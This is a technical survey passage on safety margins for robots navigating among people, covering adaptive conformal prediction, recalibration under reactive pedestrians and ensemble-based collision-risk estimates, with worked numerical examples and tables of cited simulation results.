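A robot among people needs to allow for errors in predicting both their motion and its own. If one margin covers the people's motion with a risk of 3% and another covers the robot's motion with a risk of 2%, a planner that adds the two margins has a total risk of at most 5%. This leaves extra clearance, because the robot would need the full sum only if both errors were large and brought it and the person closer together.

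## Margins that adjust while the robot is moving

A margin from split conformal prediction is valid only while people behave as they did in the calibration recordings. Adaptive conformal inference does not require this. After each step, the robot checks whether the person was inside the last prediction region, then widens the next region after a miss or narrows it slightly after a hit. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches the target however people behave, but the misses can still happen when they are most dangerous.

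### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method for any stream of forecasts. The robot keeps a working error level δₜ, which starts at the target δ and determines which past error becomes the margin. Let eₜ be 1 if the true position was outside the region at step t, and 0 otherwise. The next level is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\eta\,(\delta-e_t),$$

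where η is the learning rate. With a 10% target and a learning rate of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss.

Suppose the robot calculates its margin from the last 100 forecast errors with the same rank formula as split conformal prediction. Then a pedestrian turns, and three forecasts in a row miss.

| | Working level | Margin |
|---|---|---|
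| Start | 10% | 10th largest error |
| After one miss | 5.5% | 5th largest error |
| After two misses | 1% | Largest error |
| After three misses | −3.5% | Infinite |
| Nine hits later | 1% | Largest error |

The misses also add large errors to the last 100, which widens the margin further.

When the level is zero or less, the region must never miss. No recorded error is large enough to ensure that, so the rule makes the region infinite. This guarantees a hit at each of the next nine steps, which keeps the long-run miss rate at 10%. But an infinite region covers the whole room and leaves the planner with no valid plan. If the robot updates ten times a second, it has no valid plan for 0.9 seconds.

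A smaller learning rate makes such jumps rarer but slows the response. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their tests on forecasting stock-market volatility. With that rate and a 10% target, the level falls below zero only after 23 misses in a row.

### Scoring forecasts several steps ahead

A robot that forecasts half a second ahead has to wait half a second to learn the error. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, handle this by scoring old forecasts. At time t, the robot compares the person's position with the forecast for time t that it made τ steps earlier:

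$$R_t^{\tau}=\|y_t-\hat y_{t\,|\,t-\tau}\| .$$

The method keeps a separate working level and list of errors for each forecast step τ. With a ten-step horizon, each new observation updates ten margins. The planner adds each margin to the required clearance at the matching forecast step, as Lindemann and colleagues do.

The margins for distant steps adjust with a delay. If a pedestrian turns now, the robot must wait ten steps to measure the full error of the ten-step forecast it has just made. Until then, its ten-step margin mostly reflects how the person moved before the turn. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that old and new errors have different distributions, but consider the old errors a good guide to the new ones. Their theorem does not depend on this assumption because it covers only one-step forecasts.

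### What the theorem guarantees

The proof is short. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

$$\delta_{T+1}=\delta_1+\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\delta-e_t).$$

The level can never fall below −η, because once it is negative the region is infinite and the next step is a hit. Rearranging gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\ \le\ \delta+\frac{\delta_1+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

In the worked example, the number of misses can exceed 10% of the steps by at most three. The proof makes no assumption about how people move, so the bound holds even if they react to the robot. Dixit and colleagues apply this result to the planner. If the planner finds a valid plan at every step, the average probability of keeping the required distance is at least 1 − δ, minus the same correction term.

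In practice they replace the infinite margin with a finite cap, based on how far an obstacle could deviate in one step. The proof still works if no error can exceed the cap. But they also stop the working level from falling below zero, which breaks the proof. In the worked example, the third miss would lower the level only to zero instead of −3.5%. Two hits would bring it back to 1%, and the next step could be another miss. In the worst case, one step in three would be a miss, compared with the target of one in ten.

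### Averages and single moments

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the online guarantee weaker than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. Dixit and colleagues set out to limit the risk at every time step, but their theorem limits only the average. In *Data-Driven Safety-Critical Autonomy in Unknown, Unstructured, and Dynamic Environments*, Wei (2024) restates the goal of that joint work as limiting the average risk.

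A robot could use an infinite margin at nine steps out of ten and no margin at the tenth, and it would still meet a 10% target for misses. The update rule isn't that extreme, but a long run of hits can allow several misses in a row later, possibly at a bad time. Suppose a robot leaves a crowd and spends 40 steps near people who walk steadily. The margin still reflects errors from the crowd, so every step is a hit and the working level rises from 10% to 30%. If someone then turns towards the robot, seven forecasts in a row can miss before the level falls below zero, which takes 0.7 seconds at ten updates a second.

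Fixed margins with a guarantee for each step have a related problem on long trips, because every step is another chance for the margin to be too small. In *Safe-Ballbot*, Vu and Nguyen (2026) simulated a robot that balances on a ball among obstacles that turn unpredictably. They calibrated the margins in advance for 90% coverage at each forecast step. In 30 short runs with two obstacles, the robot collided seven times without these margins and never with them. In a 90-second run among three obstacles, it collided three times without them and once with them.

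The robot replanned 900 times in the 90-second run, so a 10% miss rate allows about 270 misses for any given forecast step. Nearly all of these would be harmless, but a guarantee based on the number of misses gives them the same weight as one that causes a collision.

### The first minutes

The correction term in the bound shrinks as the run gets longer, but at first it can be larger than the target. The table shows the highest miss rate that the bound allows for a 5% target. A robot that replans twice a second, like the simulated car of Lindemann and colleagues, completes 60 steps in a 30-second trip. A robot that replans 20 times a second completes 1,200 steps in a minute.

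| Learning rate | Excess misses allowed | Miss rate over 60 steps | Miss rate over 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| 0.005 | 11 | 23% | 5.9% |
| 0.0008 | 63.5 | No limit | 10.3% |

A higher learning rate therefore gives a better guarantee for a short trip, but it also makes the margin change more abruptly. Gibbs and Candès consider the bound roughly tight just after the start, unless the designer knows that the starting level is good.

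Wei uses the bound to set a target miss rate for short runs that is lower than the real limit. With a learning rate of 0.05, a robot that must keep its miss rate within 5% over 80 steps should aim for 2.5%. At that learning rate, the method doesn't work for runs shorter than 40 steps, because the target would be negative. The minimum rises to 220 steps for a learning rate of 0.005 and 1,270 for 0.0008, and an encounter with one pedestrian may be much shorter than that.

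These are worst cases, and a robot's margins can also start out too wide. Dixit and colleagues forecast the motion of a simulated double pendulum with a target miss rate of 10%, but only 0.9% to 2.4% of the one-step forecasts missed. Wei attributes this to the small learning rates, which shrank the regions slowly. Higher learning rates would bring the miss rate closer to 10%, but the regions would vary more in size.

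### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues tested their planner in simulation on a drone that replanned 20 times a second and looked half a second ahead. A frisbee flew towards it from different positions, with different speeds and spins. The predictor fitted a linear model to recent positions, although the frisbee's motion was nonlinear. To avoid choosing a single learning rate, the software ran ten in parallel, from 0.0008 to 0.13, and gave more weight to those with better past coverage.

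The adaptive margins were compared with two alternatives in 1,000 simulations at each risk level. One estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or refitting the forecast to resampled data. The other used a Kalman filter, which combines a motion model with noisy measurements to give a Gaussian forecast.

| Margins | Risk level | Valid plan found | Frisbee avoided, if a plan existed | Average closest distance |
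|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.5% | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.9 m |
| Bootstrap | 2.5% | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 m |
| Kalman filter | 2.5% | 97.1% | 100% | 5.3 m |
| Adaptive | 5% | 80.9% | 100% | 2.7 m |
| Bootstrap | 5% | 90.3% | 100% | 5.0 m |
| Kalman filter | 5% | 97.6% | 100% | 4.3 m |

The adaptive planner made the smallest detours, which Dixit and colleagues present as its main advantage. But it also most often failed to find a plan, in 16% to 19% of cases compared with about 3% for the Kalman filter. The theorem does not cover these cases, and the avoidance rates exclude them, so the rates do not show that the adaptive planner was as safe overall. Dixit and colleagues blame the failures on sudden changes in the size of the regions when the learning rate is too high.

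Computing the margins from only the last 30 measurements may have contributed, because a finite conformal margin for a 2.5% target needs at least 39.

Wei later used the adaptive margin only for the next step and Kalman-filter margins for the rest of the plan. As in the CARLA experiment, the planner could violate the constraints on those later steps for a penalty. In simulations with a frisbee and Gaussian measurement noise, the robot succeeded in 99.7% of runs at a risk level of 5%, 72.9% at 25% and 2.8% at 40%. The risk level applies to each step, so a level that seems moderate can make failure almost certain over a whole run.

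Wei also flew a real drone along a figure eight while a person steered an obstacle into its path at random times. With a risk level of 5%, the drone avoided the obstacle. The test shows that the method can run on hardware, but it is too small to check whether the 5% risk level holds.

### Changing the margin in metres

The jump to an infinite margin happens because the rule adjusts a probability, and the margin grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A designer can adjust the margin C itself instead:

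$$C_{t+1}=C_t+\eta\,(e_t-\delta),$$

with η now in metres. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, credit Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) with an update of this kind. It is a proportional rule, because each change is proportional to the difference between the latest outcome and the target.

With a 10% target and η = 0.2 m, a miss adds 0.18 m and a hit removes 0.02 m. Three misses in a row widen a margin of 0.6 m to 1.14 m, so the robot may still find a way through. Unlike the infinite margin, this one does not rule out a fourth miss. The long-run guarantee now requires a limit on the size of errors. If no error exceeds 3 m, the margin stays below 3.18 m, and the number of misses can exceed 10% of the steps by about 13 instead of three.

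A proportional-integral rule adds a second term that depends on the total excess of misses so far:

$$M_{t+1}=C_{t+1}+r(E_t),\qquad E_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(e_i-\delta).$$

M is the margin the planner uses, and the function r is nearly flat around zero but steep for large values, so it adds little after an isolated miss and much more after a cluster. Suppose r(E) is 0.1·E·|E| metres. One miss gives E = 0.9 and a total margin of 0.86 m, only 0.08 m more than the proportional rule alone. Three misses in a row give E = 2.7 and a margin of 1.87 m, which is 0.73 m more. The extra margin also fades slowly. Each hit reduces E by only 0.1, so it takes 27 hits to bring E back to zero after three misses.

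### Adjusting caution from observed losses

All these rules react to every forecast error, including errors about people who are nowhere near the robot's path. Lekeufack and colleagues avoid this by leaving out prediction regions altogether. Their conformal controller adjusts a single number λ that sets how boldly the robot acts. After each step, the robot observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates

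$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\varepsilon-\ell_t),$$

where ε is the acceptable average loss. A high loss makes the robot more cautious. After t steps, the average loss is at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{t}.$$

This holds if the robot can fall back on a safe setting, λ_safe, such that whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. The K steps give the robot time to brake or turn. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) uses the same condition for several robots that each choose their own actions.

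Prediction regions always have a safe setting, because an infinite region contains every possible outcome. But when the loss measures physical safety, there may be no value of λ that keeps it low, because a person can walk into a robot that has already stopped.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on a video of a busy pedestrian crossing area from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead recordings. A simulated robot had to cross the scene. The controller raised the weight that the planner gave to staying away from people whenever the nearest person was less than 2 m away, and lowered it otherwise. The table shows some of the runs.

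| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Average distance to nearest person | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on avoiding people | 8.6 s | Yes | 4.1 m | 0.16 m |
| Adaptive prediction regions, η = 0.1 | 24.7 s | Yes | 4.8 m | 0.79 m |
| Conformal controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 3.3 m | 0.61 m |
| Conformal controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 3.6 m | 1.27 m |
| Large fixed weight on avoiding people | Never arrived | No | 6.3 m | 2.27 m |

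The controller also avoided collisions at learning rates of 100 and 500. The planner with adaptive regions collided at all three learning rates tested. After a wrong forecast about someone far away, it enlarged its regions until they blocked the robot, and pedestrians sometimes walked into the stationary robot. The pedestrians' motion was recorded, so they could not step aside as real people might have.

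The settings made this freezing more likely. The adaptive regions had a 1% target and a learning rate of 0.1, so one miss lowers the working level from 1% to −8.9%. Each hit then raises it by only 0.1 percentage points, so the region stays infinite for the next 90 steps. A less strict target or a proportional rule might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

The controller's guarantee concerns the average distance to the nearest person, with a target of at least 2 m, so it does little to rule out collisions. In the results, the planner that ignored people hit someone but still averaged 4.1 m, because it was far from everyone for most of the trip. A loss that counts only dangerously close approaches would be more relevant to collisions, although the guarantee would still be an average. The comparison used one video with the same start and goal each time, so it illustrates the method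 but cannot establish a collision rate.

### When the robot is unsure of its own position

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines adaptive prediction regions with planning under partial observation. The robot cannot see its own state exactly, so it keeps a list of possible states with a probability for each. It chooses actions by simulating many possible futures. A safety shield removes any action that could bring the robot too close to a person's prediction region within the next few steps.

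The shield ignores how likely each possible state is. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid moves one cell with a probability of 10% and two cells with a probability of 90%. If the one-cell outcome is unsafe, the shield rules out the action. The planner is therefore pessimistic about both the person's motion and the robot's. The shield also relies on the coverage target being valid for each forecast several steps ahead, which Dixit and colleagues did not prove.

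The example also shows that much of the adaptation can come from the memory instead of the update rule. With a 5% target, a learning rate of 0.0008 and a memory of 30 errors, the one-step margin is the largest remembered error, 0.736, even though the latest error was only 0.068. Each hit raises the working level by 0.004 percentage points, so the rule would need about 375 hits in a row to select the second-largest error. In practice, the margin shrinks when the largest error drops out of the memory after 30 steps, whether or not the person has become easier to predict.

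## When the robot's plan changes how people behave

Pedestrians react to what a vehicle does, so a new safety margin that changes the vehicle's plan can change how they move. Adaptive margins allow for these reactions, but they limit only the long-run share of misses. Several newer methods try to limit the risk in each run instead.

### How a new margin invalidates its own calibration

Suppose a car repeatedly passes a crossing where a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Engineers start with a margin of 1.2 m, which makes the car brake early. Most pedestrians then walk across steadily, and 90% of the forecast errors are below 0.5 m, so the engineers reduce the margin to 0.5 m. The car now accelerates past the crossing, and some pedestrians hesitate or step back, which the predictor did not forecast. Covering 90% of the errors would now take a margin of 0.92 m. If the engineers switch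 to 0.92 m, the car brakes more, pedestrians walk more steadily, and 0.67 m would be enough. Each new margin is based on errors recorded under the previous one, but changing the margin changes how the car drives, which changes how pedestrians behave and how large the errors are.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift because the robot's own controller causes the change. In their simulations of vehicles that plan around one another, they found that safety margins calibrated only once can be too wide or too narrow. When one of two vehicles used margins, only 0.3% of the forecasts missed, against a target of 15%. That vehicle took wide detours, and 9.5% of its runs failed, none of them by collision. When three vehicles all used margins, 40.4% of the forecasts missed, against a target of 10%.

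They address this by repeating the calibration. In each round, they run the vehicles with the current margins, record new errors and move the margins most of the way to the new values. After four rounds, the miss rates were 12.4% with two vehicles and 11.0% with three. The completion rate rose from 90.5% to 96.5% with two vehicles but hardly changed with three. When they also retrained the predictor in every round, the completion rate reached 97% in both settings.

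The rounds in between can be dangerous. With two vehicles, the first calibrated margins led to no collisions in 200 test runs. The next round's smaller margins led to collisions in 6.5% of runs, and the rate fell to 2.5% and then to 0.5%. With three vehicles, the margins started to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past their stopping point without retraining the predictor.

### Adding a limit on how much people can react

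Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep every round safe. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a first margin C₀ that is known to be safe, and compute a plan with it.
2. Execute the plan many times and record how people move.
3. Calculate q, the conformal margin for these recordings, scoring each run by its largest forecast error.
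4. Work out how much the errors could grow when the plan changes, and add that amount to q.
5. Compute a new plan with the resulting margin and return to step 2.

Step 4 needs a limit on people's reactions. Let u and u′ be the command sequences of two plans, and let y and y′ be the paths that the same person, with the same intentions, would take in response to each. The method assumes a sensitivity bound B such that

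$$\max_t\|y'_t-y_t\|\ \le\ B\,\max_t\|u'_t-u_t\| .$$

If a person's path moves by at most some distance, the forecast error grows by at most the same distance. The margin for round j + 1 is therefore large enough if

$$C_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+B\,\max_t\|u_{j+1,t}-u_{j,t}\| .$$

This condition is itself circular, since the new plan depends on the new margin. The planner can search for a solution by trying different margins and computing a plan for each. A faster option is to assume that the commands change by at most L_U for each metre of change in the margin. With κ = B·L_U, the smallest safe margin is then

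$$C_{j+1}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j+\kappa C_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j\le C_j,\\[2ex]\dfrac{q_j-\kappa C_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j>C_j .\end{cases}$$

In the crossing example, each metre that the engineers cut from the current margin increases the necessary margin by 0.6 m, so κ is 0.6. The table compares plain recalibration with the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues.

| Round | Plain recalibration: margin used | Margin needed | With the added amount: margin used | Margin needed |
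|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 m | 0.50 m | 1.20 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 0.92 m | 0.76 m | 0.76 m |
| 3 | 0.92 m | 0.67 m | 0.76 m | 0.76 m |
| 4 | 0.67 m | 0.82 m | 0.76 m | 0.76 m |

Plain recalibration eventually reaches the right margin, but until then the margin is too small in every second round. The added amount avoids this, but it slows progress when people react less than the designer assumed. If they did not react at all, 0.5 m would be enough throughout, but the method would still use 0.76 m in the second round and 0.60 m in the third.

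### Where the sensitivity bound comes from

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive B from Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that caused it. For a run of T steps,

$$A=L_{xu}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_{xx}^{\,t},\qquad B=(L_{yx}A+L_{yu})\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_{yy}^{\,t}.$$

In each subscript, the first letter stands for what changes and the second for the cause. The robot's state is x, the person's state is y and the robot's command is u. A limits how far the robot's state can change when its commands change by one unit. L_yx and L_yu describe how strongly a person reacts to the robot's state and commands within one step. If both are zero, people ignore the robot, B is zero and nothing needs to be added. L_yy describes how much of a change in the person's own state carries over to the next step. If it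 is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the run.

This makes the formula very loose for long runs, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulated pedestrian moves away from a car at up to 1 m/s, in runs of 50 steps (five seconds). If the two stay at least 0.8 m apart, the formula gives a B of about 190. Changing the car's velocity command by 0.1 m/s would then add 19 m to the margin, although the car can't make this pedestrian move more than 5 m off course in a run.

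They suggest estimating B and L_U from data instead, by comparing plans and reactions across a range of margins and taking the steepest changes. Under certain conditions, these estimates are valid upper bounds at a chosen confidence level. But with real people, this would mean testing the smaller margins before the method has shown that those margins are safe.

### When the margins settle

The convergence theorem requires κ to be below 1/3. Each round then multiplies the distance to the final margin by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), apart from calibration error. This factor is 0.5 when κ is 0.2 and reaches 1 when κ is 1/3. Calibration errors can leave the margin away from its final value by up to 1/(1 − 3κ) times their size, which is 2.5 times for κ = 0.2 and ten times for κ = 0.3.

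The strict limit of 1/3 comes from rounds in which the margin has to grow. If the first margin is too large and calibration is exact, the margin only shrinks, and the factor is at most 2κ/(1 + κ). This bound is below 1 whenever κ is below 1, so a designer who starts with a generous margin can expect convergence in many cases that the theorem does not cover.

A limit of 1 also appears in more general theory. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study predictors whose use changes the data, such as a credit score that determines who gets a loan. Their sensitivity L measures how much the data distribution changes when the predictor changes, so it is related to κ but not the same. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee valid and informative prediction regions in every such setting, however much data it collects. Below 1, the data needed grows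 in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much.

### A car and a pedestrian

In their first simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues had a car drive towards a goal while a pedestrian walked at 0.5 m/s and moved away from the car when it came close. They deliberately used a predictor that assumed a steady walk and ignored this reaction. The car had to stay at least 0.8 m plus the margin away from the pedestrian. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target was 90% coverage.

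With the full method, the margin shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 m and the car's cost fell, while coverage and safety stayed at the target. Plain recalibration had almost no coverage in the early rounds, and its coverage recovered only once the margin settled. Two versions that calibrated only once used a margin of about 0.54 m and also had almost no coverage.

The large drop in coverage partly reflects the design of the test. The pedestrian reacted to the car by leaving the forecast path in much the same way in every run, so a margin that was slightly too small failed almost every time. A predictor that included this reaction could have used a smaller margin. The drop in coverage also overstates the danger, because the reaction always moved the pedestrian away from the car.

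### Six quadcopters

In the other simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others that followed learned policies. Each round used 200 runs for calibration and 100 for testing. The margin started at 8 m, fell to 3.82 m after one round and was 1.02 m after five. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The versions calibrated only once kept a margin of 1.31 m and received less reward.

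No version had a collision, so this study shows a gain in efficiency, not in safety. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions, so changing the robot's plan barely altered their behaviour. They set κ to 0.6, above the limit in the convergence theorem, but the margin still settled, as the formula for shrinking margins suggests.

The guarantee for several neighbours is weaker than the paper states. The method calculates a margin for each of the five quadcopters, allowing each a 10% risk of leaving its region, and uses the largest margin. By Boole's inequality, this guarantees only that all five stay inside their regions with at least 50% probability. The measured coverage was much better.

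### What the designer must know beforehand

The method depends on a safe first margin, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the robot might follow. A reachable set can provide such a margin, but it would be very large. With an acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² and a speed limit of 2 m/s, a person standing still can move 6.7 m in five seconds. Many indoor spaces have no room for that margin, so the robot would have no first plan to learn from. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) handles such shifts differently, by reweighting calibration cases when the policy changes, but it also assumes the designer starts with a safe policy.

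The limit on reactions is harder to justify, because people make choices. A pedestrian may wait for a car at 4.1 m/s but cross in front of one at 4.0 m/s. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the two possible paths are 4.2 m apart after three seconds. B would have to be at least 42 to cover this, and the added amount would then rule out all but tiny changes of plan. A smaller B would let the robot change its plan more, but the guarantee would not cover this pedestrian.

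The robot's plan can also jump when the margin changes slightly. In the two-person scene from earlier sections, the robot can pass through the gap with a margin of 0.65 m but must detour with a slightly larger one. No finite L_U describes such a jump. The slower search still works, but it has to add B times the difference between the two plans. If the commands differ by 0.5 m/s and B is 2, it adds 1 m. The robot will then never try the gap, even if it would be safe.

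Each round also needs many runs with the same forecast. In the basic method, the robot follows a fixed plan during each run, so the guarantee does not cover a robot that replans mid-run. To be 95% confident in each calibration with 1,000 runs, the method uses the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. A risk level of 5% would require at least 600 runs per round, and 1% would require about 15,000. Even with 95% confidence in each calibration, the guaranteed probability that none of 20 calibrations was unlucky is only about 36%.

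### Simulating people's reactions before moving

A robot can avoid these repeated trials if it has a good simulator of people. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) recalibrate the safety margins during planning. The robot first makes a plan that treats the forecasts as exact. It then simulates how people would react to that plan, measures the predictor's errors in the simulation, and replans with margins based on those errors. It can repeat this several times before it moves. The simulated people follow ORCA, a standard crowd model in which everyone adjusts their velocity to avoid collisions.

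Huang and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated scenes with ten people each. They compared it with fixed margins calibrated on crowds without a robot, and with adaptive margins that widen whenever the forecast for any person misses. The target was 75% coverage, where a person counts as covered if they stayed inside the regions for all five forecast steps.

| Margins | Replanning | Coverage | Goal reached without collision | Average time |
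|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Every 5 steps | 85% | 99% | 11.4 s |
| Adaptive | Every 5 steps | 91% | 98% | 11.7 s |
| Simulated reactions | Every 5 steps | 93% | 98% | 11.1 s |
| Fixed | Every step | 82% | 100% | 11.3 s |
| Adaptive | Every step | 96% | 96% | 13.0 s |
| Simulated reactions | Every step | 90% | 97% | 11.3 s |

Simulating reactions improved coverage without slowing the robot, but showed no sign of preventing collisions. The fixed margins, which ignored the robot's influence, did at least as well in both settings and exceeded the coverage target. The differences of one to four runs out of 100 could be due to chance.

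The theorem's guarantee also weakens as the number of people grows. It holds only if the plan and the simulated reactions stop changing and the planner finds a valid plan. The guaranteed probability of safety is then 100% minus 5 percentage points for each person at each step. With one person and five steps, that is 75%. With ten people and five steps, the subtracted risks add up to 250%, so the theorem no longer guarantees any level of safety.

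The biggest gap in the evidence is that ORCA controlled both the simulated people in the planner and the people in the test, so the robot had a nearly perfect model of how they would react. Huang and colleagues think this is why one round of recalibration worked about as well as ten, and they expect real people to require more. But more rounds would not correct an inaccurate simulator. If real pedestrians do not step aside as ORCA's do, the margins can converge and still be too small.

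### Generating errors for new surroundings

People's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as heavier traffic or poor visibility. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) account for such changes using a quantity the robot can measure as it operates, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that generates random samples, to produce typical forecast errors for each value of this quantity. The robot measures the current value, generates a set of errors and calculates a conformal margin from them.

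The generated errors will differ somewhat from the real ones, so the method adds a robustness term. One version allows a share ρ of the errors to be completely wrong and the rest to be off by up to ε. With many samples, a risk level of 10%, ρ = 2% and ε = 0.1 m, the robot uses the 92nd percentile of the generated errors instead of the 90th and adds 0.1 m. Estimating how much the generated and real errors differ still requires some recordings from the new conditions or similar ones.

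Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The obstacles kept to their lanes in the original data but drifted sideways by different amounts in ten test settings. The robot measured their average sideways speed. The diffusion model had trained on five of these test settings.

When the robot planned only once, margins from the original data led to frequent safety violations, and margins from generated errors without the robustness term led to some. With the term, the robot was almost always safe and coverage met the 90% target in all ten settings. Replanning prevented many of the collisions even where coverage was poor. With 500 to 1,000 generated samples, planning took less than 0.5 seconds per step, but a simulation step lasts only 0.125 seconds, so the method may need faster hardware.

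These tests do not cover reactions to the robot's own plan, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work. The other methods cover those reactions but not a move to a new setting. If a delivery robot moves from an office to a school, neither recordings from the office nor a simulator built for adults will help much in predicting how children react to it. The table shows which changes each method can handle.

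| Method | People react to a new plan | The surroundings change |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration with a sensitivity bound (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | Yes, if reactions stay within the assumed limit | Only after another safe first margin and new recordings |
| Recalibration without a bound (Binny and Dixit) | Only once the margins have settled | Only after new recordings |
| Simulated reactions (Huang and colleagues) | Yes, if the simulation settles and matches real people | Only if the simulator includes the change |
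| Generated errors (Rahaman and colleagues) | No | Yes, if the robot can measure the change and the robustness term is large enough |

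## Learned risk estimates and policies trained to respect them

The planners described so far forecast people's motion and then calculate a risk or a margin. A network can instead learn to estimate the probability of a collision directly from the robot's sensor readings and the commands the robot is considering. The network gives an estimate even for scenes unlike any in its training data, so a low estimate may reflect a lack of relevant data rather than a low risk. Designers can reduce this danger by training several networks and having the robot act on the high end of their estimates.

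### Why the average estimate is unsafe

Engineers train such a network on short pieces of the robot's recorded motion, each labeled by whether it ended in a collision. Training corrects the network's errors only on inputs that resemble these recordings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), a paper on navigation around pedestrians, warns that networks tend to be overconfident on data they were not trained on.

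A network can output a variance along with its estimate, but it learns both from the same recordings. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* that this variance describes noise in the data and may stay small for unfamiliar inputs.

They use an ensemble instead. Its networks start from different random weights, like those of Nayak and Eskandarian, but each one also trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the cases. The networks disagree most on situations that have few similar cases in the data, because their outputs there depend on the starting weights and on which cases each network was trained on.

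The pessimistic estimate adds a multiple of this spread to the mean:

$$P_{\text{high}}=\bar P+k\,s .$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the networks' estimates, and the designer chooses k. Suppose five networks estimate the collision probability on two routes, and k is 2.

| Route | Five estimates | Mean | Spread | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 6% | 5% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
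| Unfamiliar | 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 9% | 3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

A planner that compares the means takes the unfamiliar route. With the pessimistic estimates, it takes the familiar one.

### Uncertainty that slows the robot

Kahn and colleagues add the spread earlier, to the networks' raw scores. The last step in each network converts a raw score f, which can be any number, into a probability L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). This conversion maps all large negative scores to probabilities near zero, so very different scores can produce similar probabilities. Suppose two networks give scores of −12 and −4. The probabilities are 0.0006% and 1.8%, and their mean plus twice their spread is 2.7%. Adding twice the spread of the raw scores to their mean instead gives −8 + 2 × 4 = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%.

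The planner multiplies this pessimistic probability by a collision cost that grows with the square of the speed. An uncertain robot can therefore reduce its expected cost by slowing down. For example, suppose a robot's target speed is 1.6 m/s, the penalty for going slower is the square of the shortfall, and the collision cost is ten times the square of the speed. If the collision probability P does not depend on the speed, the best speed is 1.6/(1 + 10P) m/s, which is 1.26 m/s for a probability of 2.7% and 0.27 m/s for 50%.

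The robots in these tests learned from collisions, and the aim was to keep those collisions gentle. A simulated quadcopter with a camera had to fly at 0.5 m/s near a single pillar. Without the uncertainty term, it learned to fly near that speed but collided at high speed while learning. Adding the term lowered its collision speeds, though a large k slowed its learning.

Kahn and colleagues also replaced the spread with a constant to check whether any extra caution would have worked as well. A small constant did not improve safety. A very large one did, but it made the quadcopter fly much too slowly. The spread therefore contained information about where the danger was.

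There is less evidence from real robots. With the uncertainty term, a quadcopter flying around one obstacle had far fewer collisions but approached its target speed more slowly. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, based on two training runs with the term and two without. Once trained, the car avoided collisions in just under 70% of its runs either way. To compute fast enough, the real robots used five networks instead of the 50 used in simulation, which makes the spread less reliable.

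Kahn and colleagues warn that a robot stays permanently slow if its ensemble has too much spread. Caution can also prevent the robot from collecting the data that would reduce its uncertainty. Researchers usually train crowd policies in simulation because a robot cannot learn by bumping into pedestrians, as a small drone can from gentle bumps against a pillar.

### A prior that takes over in unfamiliar places

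Instead of measuring disagreement, a robot can count the similar cases in its data. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, did this for a model car driving fast through buildings it had no map of. A conventional safe planner must always be able to stop within the space it can see. At a blind corner in one of their examples, it slows the car from 4 m/s to 1 m/s. A car that has learned that hallways usually continue around corners can take the turn at 6 m/s.

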